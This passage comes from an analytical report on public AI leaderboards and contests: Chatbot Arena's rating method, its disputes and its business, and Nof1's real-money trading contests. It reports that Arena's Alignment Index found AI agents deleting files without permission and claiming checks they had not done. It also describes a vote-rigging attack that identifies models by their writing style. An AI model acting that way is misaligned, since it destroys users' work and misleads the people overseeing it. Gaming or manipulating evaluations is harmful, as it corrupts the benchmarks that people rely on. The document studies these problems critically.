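Investors have funded humanoid robot companies without waiting for such trials. Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, five months after Fortune's article about BMW. Unitree, a Chinese company famous for robots that dance, box and do backflips, sold shares to the public in Shanghai in August 2026. It raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $905 million), according to ChinaTechNews' *Unitree's Record IPO and China's Humanoid Robotics Industry* (2026). *Unitree IPO to test valuations as venture capital floods China robotics* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July the company had planned to raise only 4.2 billion yuan.

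Unitree offered a tenth of the company at a price that valued it at about 61 billion yuan, or 36 times its 2025 revenue. Investors applied for more than 8,000 times as many shares as were available to them. That figure overstates their enthusiasm, because small investors in China enter a lottery for new shares and pay only if they win.

Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026) reports that Unitree became widely known after its robots performed at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show. Their dances were choreographed, so they didn't show that the robots could do useful work. But investors could also see that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other company, and that its revenue had grown more than tenfold in two years. Robot dogs brought in 42% of that revenue. The dancing may have helped sell both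 the robots and the shares, but the accounts don't show how much.

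## Chatbot Arena: public votes as a ranking and a business

In May 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone with a browser can try chatbots and judge them. They later turned the project into a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. AI companies quote its ranking when they launch a product.

### From one vote to a rating

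A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, such as asking for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees which model wrote each answer.

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would come out too high. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles the rating systems in chess. Every AI model gets a rating R, and the probability that a voter prefers model i's answer to model j's is

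P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)).

If model i is 50 points ahead of model j, then (Rj − Ri)/400 is −0.125, 10^−0.125 is about 0.75, and model i's probability of winning is 1/1.75, or about 57%, so it still loses about 43% of comparisons. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%.

Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the full set of votes most probable. If there were only two models and one had won 57 of their 100 comparisons, it would be rated 49 points higher. With hundreds of models, the software can also compare two that voters never compared directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, the formula predicts that A would beat C 64% of the time.

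The ratings look more exact than they are. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 6 points, so its true rating could easily be 12 points higher or lower than the published one. Arena has always published these ranges and the ties they imply, but headlines about a new leader have little room for them.

The scale also has no fixed zero, so a rating of 1,400 is informative only when compared with the ratings of other models. If every model became much more helpful, or users became much harder to please, the ratings could stay the same.

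### What voters reward

Visitors can usually tell whether an answer did what they asked and was pleasant to read. They have a much harder time telling whether it is true, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. The votes are therefore a good measure of which chatbot people like, but a much weaker measure of knowledge.

In March 2026 Arena's staff put questions with nonsensical premises to more than 80 models. According to Arena, individual models clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions. A visitor who believes the premise may well vote for a model that accepts it, so the gap between votes and accuracy could be large. In July the company added a leaderboard based on factual accuracy as well as votes.

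Presentation also affects votes. The programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better (Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). In August 2024 the Arena team tried to correct for this by adding terms to the rating formula for how the two answers differed in length and in their use of headings, bold type and lists. This let the software estimate each feature's effect on votes and remove it from the ratings. Length had by far the biggest effect. In the corrected ranking, some small models with long, tidy answers fell and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later made this ranking its default.

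The correction is an improvement, but it deducts the same amount for extra length whether the added text is padding or information the visitor needed. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure.

The voters are not a random sample of the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards software developers. It cites a check of 33,000 published conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The share of requests in languages other than English also grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian could gain on its rivals without improving.

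Willison was suspicious of the ranking because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was only 20th. The same model was first that month on OpenRouter, which sells businesses and programmers access to many companies' models and ranks the models by how much text they process for its customers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed OpenRouter's ranking as an alternative to Arena, because people who pay for a model have a reason to choose carefully. OpenRouter's figures reflect price as well as quality, though, and Willison points out that one very large customer could change the order by switching models. The two rankings probably disagreed mainly because they measured different things, since someone who uses a model to write software all day cares less about a charming first answer.

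### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score that put one of them, Maverick, near the top of the leaderboard. But the model on Arena was an "experimental" version that differed from the one Meta had released to the public.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked. Many of the model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to tighten its rules and added the public version of Maverick to the site, where it entered at around 32nd place.

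Meta had labelled the advertised score as that of an experimental chat version, so the claim was literally accurate, much like the caption on Tesla's 2016 driving film. It could still mislead a programmer who chose Maverick because of the score and then downloaded a model that voters liked much less. The episode also showed that a company could raise a model's rank considerably by adjusting its manner, which made people ask how many versions Meta had tried.

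### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh and colleagues answered three weeks later. They had combined records of 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 organisations between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in secret, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site early in 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' outputs about their own identity. These outputs can be wrong, so the number of secret models attributed to any one company is an estimate.

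By that count, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main site before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten on the main site. The researchers found no private variants from universities. A company could report selectively by testing several variants at once and publishing a score only for the one it released.

Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena. They disclose in the paper that they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in few comparisons. Their ties to Cohere are a reason to check each claim, especially since LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

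The paper describes an unstated policy that favoured a few companies in private testing. LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or Elon Musk's xAI. That is a fair answer to the charge that Arena shut Cohere out, but LMArena did not compare Cohere with Meta. It also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

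Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because visitors then enjoy the site more, and that the best models often come from the biggest companies. Extra comparisons make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more examples of what Arena's visitors ask, but they don't raise the rating by themselves.

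LMArena also accused the paper of undercounting open models, which had 40.9% of the total by LMArena's own figures. The two sides mostly disagree about what "open" means. The paper gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything used to build them. Together these make up 38.6%.

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Arena removed 89% of open-source models, about 88% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones. Nearly all old models disappear, so the difference between these groups is much smaller than the words "silently deprecated" might suggest. But removals can distort the ranking if visitors' requests change afterwards. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task, and when one model was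 retired before the second kind became common, the final order of the other three changed. The simulation shows that the problem is possible, but it doesn't measure how much Arena has been affected. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### Does training on Arena's data help?

A company that sees what visitors ask can train its next model on similar requests. Those requests are fairly predictable. In nearly 200,000 conversations that Cohere received through Arena, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

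To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on the 57-subject exam |
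|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

*Results of the training experiment by Singh and colleagues. The exam is Massive Multitask Language Understanding.*

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. The exam scores did not improve, and the researchers conclude that the training mostly taught the model to do well on Arena. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a multiple-choice exam would hardly register a real improvement in answering open-ended requests. The flat scores show only that the model had not learned more facts.

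LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a machine, with no human votes. The researchers had chosen it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own ranking. But the objection was reasonable in 2025, because a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained for one test will gain as much on the other.

Arena's own later work has weakened this objection. In October 2026 Arena described a way of training image generators on 5 million of its visitors' votes, combined with scores against written criteria. The method raised the model FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes. This was a different kind of model, and the votes were only part of the method. Still, the result is good evidence that a developer with a lot of Arena's data can climb Arena's rankings.

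### Luck and taste

The most heated dispute was over how much a company gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. Such a gain can have two separate causes.

If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model under different codenames and each receives 3,000 votes, chance alone will give their ratings a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated copy will look about 13 points better than it is. Another 3,000 votes for that copy will halve this advantage on average, and with enough new votes it will disappear.

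Now suppose that the 27 variants really do differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The ratings vary because of both taste and luck, and the combined standard deviation is

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21.

The top variant will rate about 42 points above the average. Roughly 400/440 of that lead, or 38 points, reflects voters' actual preferences. The other four points will disappear as Arena collects new votes, but the 38 will remain.

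LMArena's reply addresses the role of luck well. LMArena calculated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to what the first example would give, and said that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also agreed to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

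LMArena answered that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is right if "better" means Arena's visitors like it more. But the 38 points could come from clearer explanations or from more flattery, and the rating would be the same either way. A rival that enters only one variant can also expect only an average result from its models, so it could rank lower even if they were somewhat better on the whole, as Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation.

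The size of the gain in practice depends on how much real variants differ, which nobody outside the companies knows. The paper's figures are inconsistent. In a summary box, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. The first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions of the same model, and the second about 27. LMArena was right that the researchers had picked the spread themselves, and the smaller figure is much easier to believe.

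The researchers also tested this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that kept only the higher-rated copy would have gained four places by luck, without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059. Their margins also overlap slightly, so the gap is consistent with voters preferring one version but doesn't establish that they did.

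The paper's main recommendations were that Arena should publish every variant's score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena adopted neither in its response. Willison had asked only for a footnote beside each leading model showing how many variants its maker had tried and how they scored. He complained that Arena's first public replies had not addressed cherry-picking. With a footnote, a company could still choose the best of 27 variants, but readers could discount the result.

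### How secure is first place?

Dishonest voters can also distort a ranking by public vote. The site hides the models' names, but an attacker can often recognise a model by the way it writes and then vote for it every time. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, roughly a thousand votes would be enough to alter the ranking if the site had no protection against bots.

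The formula shows why so few votes are needed. If a model has won half of its 3,000 comparisons and an attacker adds 1,000 wins, its share rises to 62.5%, which is worth almost 90 points. In practice the attack would take more work, since the attacker would have to open many comparisons to meet the right model each time. The experiment used an offline copy of Arena, so it does not show that anyone has carried out the attack on the real site or that Arena would fail to notice.

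A ranking built from honest votes can also be fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of about 57,000 votes, removing two was enough. Those two were the most influential votes, and removing a random pair would almost never change the leader. The result mainly confirms that the top two models were practically tied, which Arena's published ranges already show.

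Polymarket and Kalshi, two websites where people bet on future events, have offered contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. These bets need a single winner, and the sites have used Arena's text leaderboard to decide it. "Best" in these contracts therefore means ranked first on that leaderboard, a definition few people would have chosen. Some contracts specified the ranking without the correction for style, which is a setting on the leaderboard's web page, so that setting could determine who got paid.

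These markets can be useful for forecasting the leaderboard. They have all of Arena's weaknesses as forecasts of which company has the most capable AI, and they also give outsiders a financial reason to influence the votes. Employees who know how a secret variant is performing would have an advantage over other bettors.

### The site in the news

Arena gave the press a league table that anybody could understand, whereas few readers understand the long tables of benchmark scores that companies publish. The Wall Street Journal called the project the AI industry's obsession. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that the site had signalled the arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, before the company became famous. That was a success for public voting. The voters did not know whose answers they were reading, so they could not hold the developer's obscurity against it.

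The same format turns very small differences into news. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly lead twice in a week unless it had been testing several variants at once. Each change gave the new leader something to announce, whether or not users would have noticed a difference between the models.

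The media scholar Sam Hind analyses arenas of this kind as devices for capturing attention, and the secret tests fit that description. In August 2025 visitors were trying an unidentified image editor codenamed "nano-banana", which turned out to be Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Arena then invited people to try it on the site. Google got votes and much curiosity before the launch, and Arena got visitors. The visitors got free use of models they might otherwise have had to pay for, which is why so many are willing to vote.

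Angelopoulos, the company's co-founder and chief executive, has compared the voting to democracy, writing that "Voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people" (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). The comparison is attractive but rather generous, because there is no register of voters, some people vote hundreds of times while most people never vote, and a developer can enter 27 versions of a model. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a competing site in September 2025 with voters in more than 100 countries and separate rankings by age, region and profession. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Scale presented this as an improvement on sites that mostly attract technology enthusiasts. Such breakdowns would help, though Scale was not neutral either, because Meta had bought almost half of it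 that June.

### From student project to $3.1 billion

Arena began as a student project with no product to sell. When it became a company in spring 2025, LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". On 16 September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed reports on how Arena's visitors respond to their models. Buyers also get samples of the underlying votes and a guaranteed delivery date.

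| Date | Event | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raises $100 million | about $600 million | |
| September 2025 | Starts selling evaluations | | |
| January 2026 | Raises $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | Announces revenue milestone | | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Raises $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

*Arena's funding and revenue, from the company's announcements and press reports. The first valuation follows from the company's statement that the second was nearly three times as high.*

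LMArena (2026) announced the January round and the valuation in a press release. The company attributed its growth to "huge demand" from AI developers for feedback on their models. The October figures and the January revenue come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the revenue. By these numbers, investors paid about 57 times annualised revenue in January and at most 31 times in October. In October they were still counting on a lot of growth, but existing sales supported more of the price.

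The annualised figures deserve some caution because Arena's customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Angelopoulos acknowledged this. A few months with many new models could produce a high annualised figure that Arena would not reach if releases then slowed.

The public ranking and the paid service depend on each other. By the end of June 2026, the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The ranking attracts visitors, and Arena sells their votes. It has also used the votes to build Max, a service that sends each request to the model predicted to handle it best. Arena therefore has a much stronger financial interest in public attention than it had as a university project.

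### When the contestants are the customers

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, an interview with the founders, asks whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. The founders call their position "structural neutrality".

There is no evidence that any customer has bought a higher place, which is the most obvious worry, and the design makes it difficult. Voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, LMArena has committed to using the same method for every model with "no preferential treatment", and its income does not rise when a particular customer wins. In December 2025 it published the software that turns votes into ratings, and the following April it released its full leaderboard history. Outsiders can use these to check much of the arithmetic. Sacra's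 *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, argues that community trust is effectively Arena's product, so the company would have a lot to lose from cheating.

It would be a mistake, however, to look only for outright cheating.

The rules about private variants, sampling and retirement matter more, because they affect every company's chances and Arena can set them without changing any votes. Sacra reports that Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations, comparisons and votes that customers run, so the limit of three private variants that Singh and colleagues proposed could now cost Arena money. Arena may have good reasons to reject such a limit, but readers can no longer assume that it considers only the quality of the ranking.

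Arena is therefore only partly a third-party evaluator. Its earnings don't depend on any single result, but it needs the big developers to keep coming back. They also need Arena as long as journalists and buyers care about its ranking, so it has some freedom to displease them. It used that freedom mildly when it publicly criticised Meta over Llama 4, before Arena had a paid product.

Arena has since begun to judge its customers' models on more than popularity. On 8 October 2026, around the time of its latest funding round, it introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work. Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and finds that newer generations do better. It also reports that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had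 not done.

This is better evidence than a vote on two emails, because whether an agent deleted a file can be checked against a record, and the people using it were not trying to test its honesty. It is also unflattering to companies that Arena would like to keep as customers. But ordinary use is a poor way to find rare failures. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300 of them, and a model that did something disastrous once in 10,000 sessions would have about a 72% chance of not doing it in any of them.

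## Alpha Arena: chatbots trading real money

From 18 October to 3 November 2025, a start-up called Nof1 let six AI models trade on a live market with $10,000 each, while a public website showed their balances. It called the contest Alpha Arena, after "alpha", investors' word for a return better than the market's. A pleasant manner can win a chatbot votes on Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't help with trading. The contest also has an advantage over an exam, because future prices can't be in a model's training data and so no model can have memorised the answers.

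### How the models traded

The models traded *perpetual futures* on Hyperliquid, an online cryptocurrency exchange. A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that follows the price of an asset, in this case one of six coins, including bitcoin. A trader who goes *long* gains when the price rises, and one who goes *short* gains when it falls. *Leverage* means betting more than the money put down. With 20-fold leverage, a trader who puts down $100 can go long on $2,000 of bitcoin, so a 5% rise doubles the money and a 5% fall wipes it out.

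*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, which Nof1 posted during the contest, describes one such trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude put down about $3,350 to go long on $67,000 of bitcoin. Bitcoin rose 2.8% in less than 16 hours and reached Claude's chosen selling price. Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. It had also set an order to sell if bitcoin fell by 1.5%, which would have cost it about $1,000.

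Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model the same instructions, recent prices and trading volumes, standard indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account, but no news. The model could open a position, hold it or close it, and had to give a reason, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a plan for exiting the position. During the bitcoin trade, Claude received new data and chose to hold 443 times in a row.

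### The final balances

Only the two Chinese models made money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) both report this, but they give different figures for the four models that lost money.

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
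| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $3,733 | $4,126 |

*Final balances in Season 1. The Protos column follows from its figures for each model's profit or loss.*

ForkLog credits its list to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, who posted about the result on the closing day, and adds that the contest's website showed worse figures. The list may date from before the losing models closed their last positions. The Protos figures are probably final, because they match later reports, such as the 62.66% loss for GPT-5 in Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*. By those figures, the six accounts together lost 28% of their money.

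The balances swung widely during the contest. DeepSeek was up 14% on 20 October and 22% on the 23rd, and by the 27th both DeepSeek and Qwen had at least doubled their money. On the 31st, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, DeepSeek was in first place with a gain of 46%. Over the next three days it lost more than a quarter of its balance and finished second, up 5%. GPT-5 had lost 75% by 31 October, but it increased its remaining money by almost half in the same three days.

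### Early headlines and copied trades

On 20 October, two days into the contest, Finbold's *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025) reported that DeepSeek and Grok had gained more than 14% "by the end of the experiment". Grok finished the contest with 45% less money than it started with. The same day, blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025) described Coinpilot, a service for copying the models' trades. Until the contest closed, anyone who copied Grok from that day would have lost more than half their money, and anyone who copied DeepSeek from its peak a week later would have lost about half. Nobody seems to have published how many people did so.

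Other headlines presented the standings as a contest between countries. ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* used figures from 23 October. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* said that Western models had lost 80% of their capital in a week, although the article itself put Grok's loss at close to 20%. No model had lost as much as 80% by the end.

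Chinese models finished first and second, and Jiemian's headline, *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, is accurate. Stocktwits went further and treated the result as evidence that Chinese AI was beginning to rival, and sometimes surpass, Western systems. Stocktwits drew on the South China Morning Post for its report and disclosed that the newspaper belongs to Alibaba, Qwen's maker.

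That inference was weak even on the final figures. If six models finish in random order, the two Chinese ones will take the top two places one time in 15. The winner, Qwen, was also the only model that Nof1 ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Anyone who treats the profits as a measure of intelligence has to explain that result.

### Why 17 days are too few

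The usual measure of a trading record is the *Sharpe ratio*. It is the average return above what safe savings would earn, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they vary. A fund that beats safe savings by an average of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be pleased with.

Call the average yearly return above safe savings μ and its standard deviation σ. Over T years, chance typically moves the average by σ/√T. Dividing the average by this error gives the t-value:

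t ≈ μ / (σ/√T) = (μ/σ) × √T = Sharpe ratio × √T.

Researchers usually look for a t-value of at least 2, because a trader with no skill gets that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The t-value is the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years traded, so a trader with a ratio of 1 needs a four-year record to reach 2. Seventeen days are 0.047 of a year, and the square root of 0.047 is about 0.216. Reaching 2 in that time would take a ratio of at least 2/0.216, or about 9.3, which hardly any investor sustains.

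Qwen came nowhere near that. In the last week, its balance fell from about $20,000 to $12,232. If its balance typically moved by 10% a day, chance would typically move it by 10% × √17, or about 41%, over 17 days. Qwen's gain of 22% is about half of that. Even a t-value of 2 would have been weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because the winner was the best of six. Among six independent traders with no skill, at least one will get above 2 about 13% of the time. Bitcoin Magazine made the same objection without the arithmetic, comparing the balances to a random walk, in which chance decides each step.

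The losses are a little easier to explain, because every trade costs a fee whether or not it succeeds. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of what it lost. Qwen made only 43 trades but paid $1,654, because its positions were large. Blockworks' *AI trades on Hyperliquid* suggests buying and holding bitcoin as an obvious baseline for the models to beat. Bitcoin ended the contest within a few per cent of its starting price, so that strategy would have beaten all four American models.

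### How the prompt shaped the bets

Nof1 acknowledged most of this in its post while the contest was still running. It warned that early successes might be luck, that the sample was small and the period short, and that the rankings had varied between trial runs. It also admitted that the prompt might have biased the results.

The trial runs give good reason to worry about the prompt. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the wrong order even though the instructions explained it. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made the models behave inconsistently. In another test, Nof1 limited a smaller Gemini model to three "hold" decisions in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it issued a meaningless change of plan before going back to holding.

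The early models also traded so often that fees dominated their results. In response, Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger bets, allowed leverage, and told the models to bet more when they were more confident. But it also found that Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence, and that confidence had little to do with performance. Under the new prompt, the model that reports the most confidence makes the biggest bets. In a short contest, the biggest bettor is quite likely to finish either first or last, so the prompt may have helped Qwen win even if Qwen predicted prices no better than the others.

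### Nof1's case for an audience

Nof1 tested the models in public with real money rather than privately with pretend money. It defends this choice by writing that "Visibility is part of the method here". Outsiders can check the trades on Hyperliquid, and Nof1 hoped the attention would expose faults in both the models and the contest, and push AI research away from exam-like benchmarks.

One strength of Alpha Arena is its public record, which let viewers confirm that every trade had taken place. Nobody could do this with the practice runs behind Tesla's 2016 film. The record was incomplete, though, because Nof1 published the messages with the market data but at first held back the system prompt, which contained the standing rules on bet size and similar matters.

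The argument from attention is weaker. SUI Group, one of Nof1's investors, counted more than 50 million social media views of the contests. More viewers can find more faults, but 17 days of trading is still a short test, and the early headlines suggest that many viewers mostly saw a ranking.

Nof1 also argues that simulated trading misses real difficulties, such as delays and opponents who exploit a trader's mistakes. These matter a great deal to a large fund, but for a $10,000 account, software could have imitated the fees and live prices fairly accurately. Nof1 could then have run a hundred copies of each model at once to measure how much each model's results vary from run to run. This would not have shown how a model copes with a different market, because every copy would have traded through the same 17 days.

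### Season 1.5

Nof1's second round ran for two weeks, ending on 3 December 2025, and had more controls than the first. Eight models traded contracts that follow the prices of Tesla, Nvidia and other American technology shares. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes the four $10,000 accounts each model had: a baseline, one that required strict limits on losses, one that showed the model its rivals' balances, and one that allowed maximum leverage.

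Together the 32 accounts lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg story in ThinkAdvisor (2026). SUI Group also reports six profits in 32 results, but for both rounds combined. One round of eight models with four accounts each would already produce 32 results.

The winner was Grok 4.20, which had entered anonymously as a "mystery model", much like the codenamed models on Chatbot Arena. Reports of its gain range from 12% to 60%:

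| Gain | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 12.11% | all four accounts together (Sina) |
| 34.59% | the account that showed rivals' balances (Sina) |
| about 47% | a "final" balance of $14,673 (Aigazine) |
| 60% | "profit in just two weeks" (the podcast Limitless) |

*Published figures for Grok 4.20 in Season 1.5.*

The 12.11% figure is the fairest summary because it includes every account. It implies that Grok's other three accounts gained less than 5% on average. The models kept trading after the official close, so the two highest figures may be balances from other days.

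Shortly after the close, Qwen and DeepSeek, the two Chinese models that won Season 1, each had about $5,950 left per $10,000, according to Aigazine. An American model was now first. Both the two weeks of this contest and the 17 days of Season 1 were too short for comparing countries, but this reversal would be expected if luck had decided much of the first result.

Azhang maintains that the models have consistent investing "personalities", and there is some evidence for this. Claude rarely went short in Season 1 and mostly went long again in Season 1.5, while Gemini was willing to go short both times. But Qwen made 43 trades in all of Season 1 and 1,418 in a single Season 1.5 account, while Grok made 158 under the same prompt. A trading habit that changes this much with the market and the instructions is evidence against a consistent personality. Sina points out that it is impossible to tell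 from the contests which tendencies are a model's own and which came from the prompt.

### Other arenas and academic tests

The finding that most models lose money has better support than any of the rankings. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 trading arenas, and the median model made a profit in only two. Every arena had at least one profitable model, so there was always a winner to write about. For example, Insider Monkey's *Claude AI September Portfolio* covered the "top 2 picks" from one model's holdings in Rallies Arena, a later real-money contest.

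Public arenas may also make AI trading look worse than it is. Moran told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that people whose AI strategies start to work will keep quiet about them, since trading pays better than attracting followers. Such selective reporting would hide successes rather than failures.

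Researchers would like longer records, but they can't get them by running a model on old prices. A model that learned in training how markets fell in March 2020 has an unfair advantage when trading through that month. Choosing test days at random can also inflate scores. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes agents that ranked futures contracts and were scored on how well their order matched the real one. In 26 of 28 runs, the score on randomly chosen days was more than 0.2 higher than in a private test. Testing in date order gave smaller gaps.

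*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) avoided the memory problem by testing models live, and was a bigger test than Nof1's. It tested 21 models for 50 days on American shares and on the betting site Polymarket, and found that a high rating on Chatbot Arena did not mean better trading. Over 50 days, a single model would still need a Sharpe ratio above 5 to establish that it had skill, but with 21 models and two kinds of market, the test is better suited to finding patterns across models.

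In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) let models trade with one another in a simulated market, which a researcher can rerun many times, changing one condition at a time. The models reliably followed whatever strategy their instructions described, which is another reason to suspect that a contest's results reflect its prompt. A simulation can't show whether a model would make money against real traders.

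Narrower questions also produce more data. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with an AI-driven fund, asks ten models to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, with access to financial filings and web search. This gives a separate prediction to check for each company. OpenAI's ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, though the firm has an interest in good results.

### What Nof1 is selling

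In May 2026 Nof1 raised $15 million in a round led by SUI Group, a listed company that holds the cryptocurrency Sui, and the hedge fund Karatage, whose founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. Nof1 plans to develop its own trading models, enter them in Season 2, and then open a platform where ordinary investors can build trading agents.

SUI Group's announcement says the losses "validated Nof1's core thesis" that today's models need specialised training and infrastructure to trade well. The contest was therefore useful to Nof1 whatever happened, because profits would have shown that AI can trade, and Nof1 could cite losses as evidence that what it was building was needed. But the losses show only that general models did badly with the prompts and data Nof1 gave them, not that Nof1's own models will do better. In Season 2, Nof1 would be both the organiser and a contestant.

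Season 2 had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans to run it for longer and compare the models with simple strategies such as buying and holding, which would address two of the main faults of Season 1. That season tested models from late 2025, and the best models a year later are far more capable.

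## Andon Labs: vending machines, a shop and a café run by AI

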